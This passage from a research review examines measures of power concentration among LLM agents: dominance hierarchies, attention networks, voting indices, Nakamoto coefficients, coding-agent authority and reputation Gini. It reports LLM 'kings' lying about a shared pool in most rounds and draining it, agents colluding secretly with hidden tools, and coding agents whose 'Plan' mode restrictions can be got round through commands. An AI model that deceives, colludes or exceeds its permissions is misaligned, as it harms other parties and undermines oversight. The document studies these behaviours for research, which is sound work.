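$$p_{ij}=\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha}{1+e^{-\beta(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Here α is the share of contests decided by pure luck, and β is the depth of the hierarchy, meaning the number of levels between a typical pair. A side one level stronger than its opponent wins 73 per cent of the time. Jerdee and Newman estimate depths of 0.7 to 1.8 for sports and games, 3.5 to 4.4 for friendships and academic hiring, and 6 to 100 for groups of animals. Each agent has only one strength in this model, so D's wins over A would have to count as upsets.

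### Dominance among AI agents

No published study appears to apply linearity, David's score or steepness to LLM agents. The closest work uses much simpler programs. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 groups of six agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs and played Chicken, a game in which both players choose "hawk" or "dove". When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves earned nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. Each agent observed only which opponent it faced.

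The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of playing hawk in their meetings was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's. The groups settled into 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle. Learning therefore produced far more order than chance would, since about 98 per cent of hierarchies among six agents would contain a cycle if coin tosses decided the relations.

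Which agent came top seems to be a matter of chance. The other 231 hierarchies were strict rankings, of which six agents can form 720. If 283 groups had each formed a ranking at random, about 234 different ones would be expected. The Gini coefficient of the number of agents each one dominates is 0.39 in every strict ranking of six, whichever agent leads. Experiments that limited what agents could observe showed that the hierarchies depended on agents being able to tell their opponents apart.

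*Beyond Consensus* (2026) measures dominance between LLM agents by having a strict judge and a lenient one discuss a text and agree on a score. If both had equal weight, the joint score should fall midway between the scores each gives alone. On Korean essays, equal weight would have shifted the score by −0.334, but the joint score shifted by −0.589. On summaries, the figures were −0.335 and −0.454. The paper concludes that the strict judge dominates. Discussion itself might also lower scores, whoever takes part, and repeating the test with two neutral judges would show whether it does.

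*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) uses regression to test whether agents that make more proposals gain authority, controlling for identity and wealth. This method can show which factors are generally associated with authority, but not which agents have authority over which others.

To apply the animal measures to LLM agents, a researcher would have to define a win. One option is to log every disagreement and give the win to the agent whose position the other adopts. Another is to fit influence weights to a discussion and compare A's weight on B with B's weight on A. In either case, the researcher would have to repeat the disagreements with the positions swapped, to rule out the LLM's own bias toward one position.

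### When agents choose their collaborators

One group of agents can also come to dominate a network because others prefer to listen to it. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studies this process in networks with two types of agent, R and B, which differ in their underlying model or in the role their prompt assigns. Each run starts with two agents of each type and lasts 100 steps. On average, half of the steps add an agent, so a run ends with about 54 agents, although the abstract describes a testbed of 100.

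In each step, a control program proposes three pairs of sender and receiver. The sender writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it. The receiver either refuses or decides how much text, how many extra rounds of communication and how much reasoning effort to grant. The program then rescales the grants so that every step adds the same total to the network. Arrows in this network point the way information travels, unlike those in a reply network, so an agent's outgoing communication is what others have agreed to hear from it.

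Attention snowballs partly because of the program. With the published settings, if type R agents have sent a share *x* of all communication so far, the program picks an R agent as an existing sender with a probability of about 0.8*x* + 0.1. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the program's choice of candidates and the agents' decisions together shape the network.

The program can't create a lasting gap between the types unless the agents prefer one of them, but it can more than double the gap that such a preference would cause. If receivers treated both types alike, R's share would drift back to 50 per cent in the long run, because half of all new agents are of type R. If receivers granted R senders one and a half times as much as B senders, R's long-run share would be about 62 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if the program picked existing senders of both types equally often.

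### Predicting the network

The mathematical model tracks Θ, the shares of incoming and outgoing communication that belong to type R. After each step, the shares change by

$$\Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\big(\Delta_{t+1}-\Theta_t\big)$$

where Δ is R's share of the communication that the step added. Later steps count for less and less, so the shares should settle at an equilibrium where the next step is expected to have the same shares as the total so far. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that there is only one such equilibrium if a certain constant is below 1. At their published settings, the constant appears to be at least 1.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the networks may still settle, but the proof doesn't guarantee it for these experiments.

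To predict the shares, the researchers fitted a small model to the receivers' decisions. The model imitates cross-attention, which neural networks use to calculate how much one piece of text matters to another. It turns the receiver's context into one list of numbers and the sender's context into another, and predicts a larger grant when the two lists match better. The model does not use the LLMs' internal attention.

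The researchers compared predictions with simulations in 50 runs each for a pair of GPT models and a pair of Gemini models. The predicted shares were off by an average of 10 and 11 per cent of the true share, and the remaining errors showed little pattern over time. The average squared relative errors were 10 and 13 per cent, equivalent to root-mean-square errors of 32 and 36 per cent, which give large misses more weight. A minority of the predictions must therefore have been much worse than the average suggests.

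### Are the central agents the capable ones?

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing its outgoing communication by its incoming communication. If there are two types, R and B, and R has 62 per cent of the outgoing total and half of the incoming total, R's influence is 1.24 and B's is 0.76. The ratio measures how one-sided an agent's communication is, whatever its volume. An agent with 2 units of outgoing communication and 1 unit of incoming communication scores 2, and so does an agent with 0.02 and 0.01 units. An agent can therefore raise its score by listening less to others.

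The stronger model gained the most influence in some networks, but not in all.

| Difference between the two types | Pairs tested | Type that generally had more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Size or version of the model | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini; Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite; Llama 3.3 70B and 3.1 8B | the stronger model |
| Model family | GPT and Llama; Gemini and Qwen; Grok and Mistral | the proprietary model (GPT, Gemini, Grok) |
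| Role only, on the same model | Explainer and Verifier; Comprehensive and Selective Analyst; Proponent and Opponent | the Explainer, Comprehensive Analyst and Proponent |
| Role, with the stronger model in the disadvantaged role | the same three pairs of roles | still the Explainer, Comprehensive Analyst and Proponent |

The researchers call the last two patterns a "glass-ceiling effect", after the invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of senior positions. They define an average form, in which one type has a much lower influence ratio in the long run, and a tail form, in which that type almost never reaches the highest ratios. The tail form matters because a type can be active in the network and still be missing from its few most influential positions.

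The prompts make both results harder to interpret. Each receiver sees the name of the sender's model, so it may prefer GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1-mini because of the name rather than what the sender wrote. Hiding the names would show whether agents recognise better work. A receiver also has some reason to prefer an Explainer to a Verifier even when both run on the same model, because each agent starts with only one of five pieces of evidence, and an Explainer provides information while a Verifier provides checks.

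To test how such networks affect answers, the researchers froze finished networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds on each of 50 questions. When the central agents were the reliable ones, the proportion of agents with correct answers rose and the proportion making false claims fell. The opposite happened when the central agents were unreliable. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the difference did not come from model strength.

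The researchers also tried to reduce the imbalance by subtracting a fixed amount from every grant that a B receiver gave an R sender. Truthfulness improved modestly when the advantaged agents were unreliable and declined gradually when they were reliable. An operator would need to know which case applied before intervening, but the Gini coefficient of communication could be the same in both. A rank correlation between each agent's centrality and its accuracy when working alone would help distinguish the two cases.

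### Authority over a shared resource

The agents in those networks had no formal authority. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies a shared-resource game whose rules give one agent authority. Four agents running on the same LLM share a pool of \$120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to \$30, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of \$120. If less than \$12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent's payoff in a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Taking another \$3 therefore earns the agent a net 25 cents and costs the other three a total of \$2.25.

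The game's four versions extend a laboratory experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. In the symmetric version, all four agents choose at once. In the boss version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same \$30 limit as they do. In the king version, one agent also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it.

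Borah ran each version five times on each of six models. The table shows the average number of rounds before the pool collapsed, then two results from the ordinary king version. The king's share is the fraction the king took of what the others had left, averaged over rounds.

| Model | No leader | Boss | King | King who can lie | King's share | Equality under the king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
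| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 30% | 0.960 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 38% | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 96% | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% | 0.855 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 42% | 0.966 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 90% | 0.930 |

The proportion of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell, compared with the symmetric game, by an average of 53 per cent under a boss, 77 per cent under a king and 87 per cent under a king who could lie. Total payoffs fell by 32, 68 and 73 per cent. Five more models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, kept the pool going in the symmetric game, but only Gemini 3.1 Flash did so in every run under an ordinary king.

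The six main models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The five runs per setting are also less independent than they seem, because Borah set the models to choose their most likely output every time. In some settings, all five runs lasted the same number of rounds.

Two checks suggest that the rules caused the collapse. When neutral names replaced "king" and "peasant", GPT-4o still sustained the pool in every run and GPT-4o-mini still exhausted it in about one round. The pool also lasted longer under a boss, who could take only a limited amount, than under a king (8.2 rounds on average, compared with 4.5). Human kings in the original one-round experiment took \$18.16 on average, close to the \$17.40 that GPT-4o kings took in their first round. GPT-4o-mini kings took \$72.60.

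Power can change what other agents do even when its holder takes little more for itself. Across the six models, games were shorter when the king took a higher share (a correlation of −0.93), but part of that link is automatic, because a king that takes everything ends the game at once. GPT-5 took almost the same average share as boss (37.3 per cent) and as king (37.5 per cent), yet its pool lasted 12 rounds under the boss and 3.8 under the king, so the king's share doesn't explain every collapse. The difference may lie partly with the subordinates. They took more than their sustainable share in 8 per cent of their decisions under the boss and in 64 per cent under the king, where they started doing so in round 1.8 on average. In their written reasoning, they often treated cooperation as futile when nothing limited the king.

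### Equal payoffs, unequal influence

The equality score in the table is 1 minus the uncorrected Gini coefficient of the agents' total payoffs, so 1 means identical payoffs and the lowest possible score for four agents is 0.25. Grok 4.1 scored 0.25 when its king could lie, because the king took all \$120 in the first round and the other agents took nothing. Averaged over the six main models, equality fell by 4.1 per cent under a boss, 11.0 per cent under a king and 20.5 per cent under a king who could lie. Payoffs can also be unequal without formal authority. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) found lower equality of rewards when some competing agents secretly colluded.

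The equality score can be high even when everyone does badly. With an ordinary king, Grok 4.1 scored 0.962, but the game lasted two rounds and the average agent earned \$29.50, compared with \$230 in the symmetric game. The score is also high when a king takes somewhat more than the others, because everyone receives the same payment from what remains in the pool, which lowers the Gini.

The score also does not show who ended up with the most. Groups running on GPT-4o and on Gemini 3.1 Flash both scored 0.960 under a king, and both kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The GPT-4o king took more than its sustainable share in 63 per cent of rounds, while its subordinates almost never did. With Gemini, the subordinates took more than theirs in every round, and the king did so in only one round in 12. The king's restraint kept the pool from running out, but it must have left the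 king the poorest of the four.

Influence was far from equal in either group. In one round, a GPT-4o king noted that its three subordinates had each taken \$12, leaving \$84, and that it usually took \$15. That round's payoffs would score 0.99 for equality. If one subordinate had instead taken its maximum of \$30, the pool would have refilled to \$102 and the game would have continued. If the king had taken its maximum of \$84, the pool would have collapsed and all four agents would have lost every later round. A Gini coefficient of the payoffs does not reflect the king's ability to collapse the pool, because the king did not use it.

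In the version where the king could lie about the size of the pool, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most models understated the pool, which gave the others a reason to take less. Adding the ability to lie did not detectably shorten the game any further (*p* = 0.34), but equality fell by another 0.10 and the king's share rose by 9 percentage points. The lie's effect on the subordinates' choices is influence, and the king's extra money is the result of that influence. A researcher could measure the influence directly by rerunning a round with a truthful announcement and comparing what the subordinates took.

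## Measures proposed for accumulated power

In Borah's shared-resource game, a Gini coefficient of payoffs did not reflect the king's power, which lay in what the king could have done to the pool. Several proposals aim to measure accumulated power more directly. Most come from work on voters, blockchains or companies, and few have produced results on AI agents.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Results on AI agents |
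|---|---|---|---|
| Power-accretion model | a network, the size of bets and a rate of redistribution | how shares of power concentrate over time | none, only simulated players with a fixed rule |
| Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices | the votes each agent holds and the number needed to win | how often each agent's vote is decisive | apparently none |
| Nakamoto coefficient | shares of a resource and a threshold for control | the smallest number of parties that can take control | apparently none |
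| Authority measures | what each participant is allowed to do | who can bring about each outcome, and with whose help | yes, for coding agents |
| Spectral measures | a matrix of who influences whom | the speed of agreement and the lines of division | partial |
| AI Power Disparity Index | expert judgements about groups of people and organisations | a profile of each group's power over the others | none, and not designed for agents |
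| Reputation Gini per round | every agent's reputation score | a series of Gini coefficients | planned, with no results yet |

### Power that feeds on itself

*Power Accretion in Social Systems* (Santalla, Koroutchev and colleagues, 2019) models agents on a network that start with equal shares of a fixed total of power. In each round, a randomly chosen agent *i* with power $w_i$ bets a fraction α of it. Neighbours that hold more than the bet must match it, and poorer ones do not take part. One of the *m* participants then wins, with a probability proportional to its power. The winner gains $\alpha w_i(m-1)$, and each of the others loses $\alpha w_i$.

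Suppose three neighbours hold 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and one of the weaker two bets a tenth of its power, so each agent stakes 0.03. The strongest agent gains 0.06 with probability 0.4 and loses 0.03 otherwise, an average gain of 0.006. Each of the others loses 0.003 on average. Here a lead also improves the odds of winning, unlike in the yard-sale model, where the coin was fair.

With only two agents, the expected share of either one after *t* rounds is

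$$w(t)=\tfrac12+\big(w(0)-\tfrac12\big)(1+\alpha)^t$$

With α = 0.01, a share of 0.51 grows on average to about 0.53 after 100 rounds and 0.70 after 300. Chance typically moves the share by 0.005 per round, so luck matters more than a small lead at the start, though a large lead rarely reverses.

Santalla and colleagues measure the shares with the Gini coefficient, Shannon entropy, the exponential of that entropy (the effective number of agents) and the "width", whose square is $\sum(w_i-1/N)^2$, where $w_i$ is agent *i*'s share and *N* is the number of agents. The squared width equals the HHI minus 1/*N*, so it gives the same information as the HHI when the number of agents is fixed.

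On a ring where each agent plays only with its two neighbours, about a third of the agents end up with nearly all the power, and the Gini coefficient levels off near 0.7. Two powerful agents can't remain neighbours, because one eventually takes the other's power. Agents with too little power to match a bet separate the powerful ones. On the other networks tested, the fraction of agents that ended up powerful was about 1/*K*, where *K* counts an agent and its neighbours. It was a fifth on a square grid and a ninth on a grid that included diagonal neighbours.

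The model also includes a tax. After every *N* rounds, each agent pays a fraction τ of its power, and the proceeds are divided equally:

$$w_i \to w_i-\tau w_i+\tau/N$$

On the ring, a tax below 3α leaves the two classes in place, while a tax of 3α or more keeps the shares almost equal. Across the networks, the change comes at about τ = *K*α, which is roughly the pace at which inequality builds up, since an agent takes part in up to *K* bets between taxes. If the rule extends to a group in which everyone plays with everyone, a single agent ends up with everything, and a larger group needs a higher tax to prevent this.

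The indices give much the same information in this model, because it ends with a few roughly equal winners and many agents with almost nothing. If a fraction *f* of the agents share the power equally, the Gini is 1 − *f* and the effective number is *fN*, so each can be calculated from the other. The paper's printed integral for the Gini omits a factor of 2 and cannot exceed 0.5, so the reported 0.7 presumably comes from the standard definition.

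Santalla and colleagues make no claim about real societies, and their players don't reason or refuse bets. To apply the model to LLM agents, a researcher would need to identify something agents win from one another that helps them win again. Attention doesn't clearly qualify, since replying to one agent doesn't necessarily take attention away from another.

*Selection as Power* (2026) studies a more specific feedback loop, in which a system repeatedly chooses among agents and reinforces its earlier choices. It tracks the share of selections that go to the most selected agent. Without constraints, this share climbed towards 1, faster at the higher of two learning rates. With constraints on the reinforcement, it rose and then levelled off below 1. A design that picked the top-scoring agents had a high share from the start, without any learning. A series of readings can therefore show whether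 a lead built up through reinforcement or came from the selection rule, but a single high reading can't.

### Decisive votes

Where agents vote, an agent's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose A holds 50 votes, B holds 49 and C holds 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. The Banzhaf index counts how often a member is decisive, meaning that the coalition would lose without it. A is decisive in all three coalitions, B only in the coalition of A and B, and C only in the coalition of A and C. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. By this index, C has as much power as B, although C holds 1 per cent of the votes and B holds 49 per cent.

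The Shapley-Shubik index applies the Shapley value, which can also divide an extreme event among agents, to a vote. The agents join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and the credit for each order goes to the agent whose votes complete the majority. A completes the majority in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each.

| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes held | 50 | 49 | 1 |
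| Banzhaf, 51 votes needed | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shapley-Shubik, 51 votes needed | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Banzhaf, 52 votes needed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Banzhaf, 51 needed, after one vote moves from B to A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold by one vote takes away all of C's power but leaves the Gini coefficient of the votes unchanged. Moving one vote from B to A makes A a dictator but raises the coefficient only from 0.327 to 0.333.

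Published versions of the Banzhaf index differ in scale. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides each count by the number of possible coalitions, which gives 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8 here. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, rescales the shares to add up to 1. The choice between Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik depends on how one assumes coalitions form. As *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains, Banzhaf treats every coalition as equally likely, while Shapley-Shubik weights coalitions by the order in which members join. The IMF study prefers Banzhaf because earlier research found that Shapley-Shubik understates the largest member's influence when there are a few large holders and many small ones. Votes weighted by reputation on an agent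 platform could easily be distributed this way.

These indices come closer to measuring power than a count of replies does. In the exchange about ordering a part, only D could spend money, so D's index would be 1 and the others' would be 0, even though D received no replies. Published studies have applied the indices to shareholders and institutions such as the IMF, but apparently not to votes among LLM agents.

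The main difficulty would be the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely. If B and C ran on the same LLM and always voted alike, they would form a bloc of 50 votes. Neither A nor the bloc could then pass anything alone, and each would have a Banzhaf share of 0.5. The index would still give A 0.6 if it were computed from the rules alone. A researcher with a log of past votes could use the coalitions that actually formed instead, but the result would then describe past behaviour as well as the rules.

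The indices also don't measure how well an agent persuades others before the vote. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* comes closer to measuring this. Its 18 agents spend 30 rounds proposing to one another how to divide their labour, and the paper scores an agent's "decision authority" by how closely the others' final allocations match its proposals to them. An agent can still score high by merely proposing what the others were going to do anyway.

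### The Nakamoto coefficient

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together control a system. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in 2017 for blockchains, where a party with enough of the computing power or voting stake can override everyone else. If $s_i$ are the parties' shares, sorted from largest to smallest, then

$$NC=\min\Big\{k:\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i>0.5\Big\}$$

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties, *k*, whose combined share of power passes a fixed threshold, whereas the top-*k* share fixes *k* and measures the share. *SoK* (2025), a review of ways to measure decentralization in blockchains, notes that some studies require a share of at least 0.51 instead of more than 0.5. A party with a share of 0.505 would give a coefficient of 2 under the 0.51 rule and 1 under the other. The review also describes a generalization to any threshold. Some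 systems need a lower one, such as networks of the Cosmos family, where a third of the voting power is critical.

In the live arena AITRAP, the top four of the 22 seats held 49.4 per cent of the total score on 25 October, and the top ten held more than 92 per cent. The fifth seat must therefore have held at least 7 per cent, which takes the top five past half, so the coefficient was 5. When Lei and Lei treated seats known to share an owner as one, the top four held 56.7 per cent, so the coefficient was at most 4. On 19 October, before the platform changed its rules, it was at most 3.

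Those numbers measure how concentrated the scores were, but they don't measure control, because no share of the score lets a seat control the arena. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) raises this problem for any system without a threshold. It also notes that the coefficient leaves out everyone outside the smallest controlling group and shows little about the distribution within it. For example, four parties with 26, 25, 25 and 24 per cent have a coefficient of 2, and so do A, B and C with 50, 49 and 1 per cent.

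The result also depends on what counts as a party. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025) lists individual nodes, their operators, organizations and ultimate owners among the possibilities. *Decentralization* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain nodes, reports the phrase "decentralisation theatre" being used for a chain that had a high coefficient but 70 per cent of its voting power on one hosting provider. A shared model could have the same effect among AI agents. Twenty agents with one vote each have a coefficient of 11, but if 14 of them run on one LLM, the coefficient is 1 when each model counts as a party.

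*Defining Decentralization* (2026) objects more broadly that the coefficient takes a system's architecture as given and measures concentration within it, while decentralization depends on relationships among the participants. The same objection applies to the Gini coefficient and entropy. For AI agents, this suggests mapping who depends on whom for models, tools and permissions before deciding which shares to add up.

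### Who can bring about an outcome

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures power by what a system lets its participants do, without needing any vote. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of passwords, and identifies the smallest groups of participants that can bring about each one. The paper applies this method to 13 configurations of three coding assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, which can edit files and run commands.

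The method produces three figures. System Authority is the fraction of listed outcomes that the system can achieve. Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group needed for each achievable outcome, a kind of Nakamoto coefficient averaged over outcomes. Principal Authority measures each participant's power. A participant earns 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two, and its score is the average over the list.

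In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. Its Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764, and the user's is 0.233. "Full Access" mode adds only two achievable outcomes, but it lets the assistant achieve all 599 without the user's approval, which raises its Principal Authority to 1.

A mode's name can be misleading. OpenCode's "Plan" mode restricts its main agent from ordinary file editing, but Chen and colleagues found that the same 537 outcomes were achievable in Plan mode as in "Build" mode, each by a single participant, because the agent could still run commands that changed files. By contrast, adding an LLM-based reviewer to Gemini CLI's default mode left the achievable outcomes unchanged but raised the average number of participants needed from 1.86 to 2.84.

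Adding agents does not necessarily divide power. When Codex creates child agents, each child has the same score as its parent, so more agents can act, but no more agents have to agree before one of them acts. A Gini coefficient over the parent and its children would be 0, which could be mistaken for evidence that power is divided.

AuthorityLens gives every outcome on the list equal weight, so a harmless action counts as much as a disastrous one, and a different list could produce a different ranking. It also measures what the rules permit, regardless of how often anyone uses the permission. A reviewer that approves every request therefore raises Authority Separation as much as one that reads each request carefully.

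*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) extends the idea from a list of outcomes to all the goals a person might have. It estimates how well the person could attain each goal, combines the estimates and takes a base-2 logarithm to give power in bits, so doubling the combined figure adds one bit. The measure includes goals the person never pursues, which suits a definition of power as an ability. However, it applies to humans rather than AI agents and requires a model of how the environment and everyone else in it would respond.

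### What eigenvalues reveal

Spectral measures start from a matrix of who influences whom and use its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which describe how opinions spread through the network. For links without a direction, the usual starting point is the Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. Here *W* holds the strength of the link between each pair of agents, and *D* holds each agent's total on its diagonal. If each agent has an opinion $x_i$, then

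$$x^{\mathsf T}Lx=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

which adds up the disagreement across all links, giving strong links more weight. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, the spectral gap, measures how quickly disagreement fades if agents keep moving towards their neighbours' opinions. The eigenvector that goes with it, the Fiedler vector, shows where the network divides most easily.

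In a network of two groups of four agents, with links of strength 1 inside each group and 0.01 between the groups, the spectral gap is 0.08 and the other non-zero eigenvalues are 4.04. Disagreement within a group therefore fades about 50 times as fast as disagreement between the groups. The Fiedler vector is positive for one group and negative for the other.

Advocates propose three warning signs for networks that mix humans and AI agents. The first is that one kind of participant comes to occupy most of the positions that connect different parts of the network. The second is that the AI agents reach agreement among themselves much faster than the humans do. The third is that the Fiedler vector comes to separate humans from AI agents, rather than one topic or sector from another. A researcher could apply the same checks to agents that run on different LLMs.

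These quantities describe how a network is connected, not how concentrated its influence is. With ten agents and links of strength 1, the spectral gap is 0.38 for a ring, 1 for a star and 10 for a network where every agent is linked to every other. The star is the most centralized of the three, but its gap falls between those of the other two, where all agents have the same number of links. The gap also doubles when every link doubles in strength, so the same network would look better connected in a busy week than in a quiet one.

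The second-largest eigenvalue can also stay the same when influence becomes less concentrated. In the DeGroot example where three agents estimated a cost, A had 75 per cent of the long-run influence. When A gave more weight to the others, its share fell to 50 per cent and the Gini fell from 0.42 to 0.17, but the second-largest eigenvalue stayed at 0.4. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 contains the agents' shares of influence, so a researcher can compute a Gini directly from it.

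One objection to the proposal is that its supporters haven't tested it on well-understood cases, such as trade between blocs before and after sanctions. Supporters reply that the mathematics is well established in network science, and that cases of lost influence with both good records and good data are hard to find. Another objection is that economists, network scientists and political scientists may have good reasons for modelling influence differently, and a single matrix would lose those differences. Supporters concede that the averaging model fails when agents anticipate one another or form alliances, which are among the behaviours that matter most for safety.

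The EPFL forecasts, the best evidence on LLM agents, correctly predicted how fast the agents would agree, but not what they would agree on. An eigenvalue may therefore help predict when agents will reach consensus even when the model behind it can't predict the outcome.

### An index of several dimensions

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a composite index that combines several indicators to assess who shapes AI. It covers academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments, but doesn't measure influence among AI agents.

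The framework draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who treated power as a relation between two parties. A description of A's power over B covers A's resources (the bases of its power), the means by which A uses them, the parts of B's behaviour A can affect (the scope), and how much A changes the probability of each action (the degree). Kim and colleagues add the cost to A of exerting influence and the cost to B of complying. They propose choosing indicators by questioning experts in rounds and summarising the answers after each round. This work has not yet been done, so the paper gives no values for the index.

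The framework could still help with agents, because it separates aspects of power that a Gini coefficient combines. In the order for a part, agent D's spending permission would be a base of power, placing the order would be a means, and the choice of supplier would be the scope. The degree of power is very close to what a researcher estimates by rerunning an exchange without one agent's messages.

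Combining the dimensions into one number is harder because the ranking can depend on how they are weighted. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on resources and 0.3 on influence, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first agent leads 0.60 to 0.55. If influence counts twice as much as resources, the second leads 0.60 to 0.50. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may not be comparable, and they plan to publish separate profiles and pairwise assessments as well. They also don't aim for zero disparity, since some differences in power are desirable, such as a government's ability to pass laws.

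### Reputation in every round

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy in which agents with different owners vote on rules that then run as code on a blockchain. Agents bid for tasks, and each has a reputation that starts at 0.5 and changes after every assessment:

$$\rho_{t+1}=\lambda\rho_t+(1-\lambda)S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the agent's latest performance score, and λ sets how slowly old results lose weight. The paper proposes computing the Gini coefficient of reputation in every round and correlating it with governance overhead, the fraction of rounds that governance procedures delay.

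The April 2026 version reports only pilot studies with five agents. It has no results from the main experiment, which involves 200 agents over 200 rounds, with ten runs of each of four configurations. The reputation analysis is secondary and has no prediction registered in advance, so even a clear result would only suggest a hypothesis.

If concentrated reputation reduces overhead, the correlation between the reputation Gini and overhead should be negative, not positive as Ruan and Zhang write. Even a negative correlation wouldn't show a causal link. Every agent starts with the same reputation, so the Gini begins at 0 and can only rise at first, while Ruan and Zhang also predict that overhead will fall over time. Two series with opposite trends will correlate whether or not one affects the other. Comparing changes from one round to the next would be a better test.

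The Gini of reputation may also be a poor guide to how unequally work is distributed. If half the agents have a reputation of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, the Gini is only 0.06. But a bid's score depends on reputation, price and how well the agent's skills match the task, so if prices and skills are equal, an agent at 0.9 always beats one at 0.7. The Gini of tasks would then be at least 0.5.

AgentCity includes a separate limit on task shares, based on the HHI. By the paper's estimate, with 15 or more producers, the limit stops any one of them from taking more than about 63 per cent of the tasks. One producer could therefore still do most of the work, which would give a Nakamoto coefficient of 1. The HHI is calculated from each producer's share, so an owner could stay under the limit by dividing the work among several agents. AgentCity links every agent to a human owner, so it could calculate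 the HHI by owner instead.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, claims that the Gini coefficient of reputation will stay below some maximum if all agents are honest. The argument is informal and relies on the decay of old reputation, a bonus for joining discussions and a cap on each agent's voting weight. The Gini coefficient for *n* agents can never exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the claim is informative only if the maximum is clearly lower than that. The cap limits an agent's voting weight but not its reputation. The paper acknowledges that one party can evade the cap by using many identities, and that agents with more computing power can participate more and so gain more influence.

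AITRAP comes closest to measuring concentration over time. The Gini coefficient of its scores was 0.582 on 22 October, 0.579 on 24 October and 0.577 on 25 October, and the share of the top four stayed between 49 and 50 per cent. Concentration barely changed across these three readings, which span less than three days.
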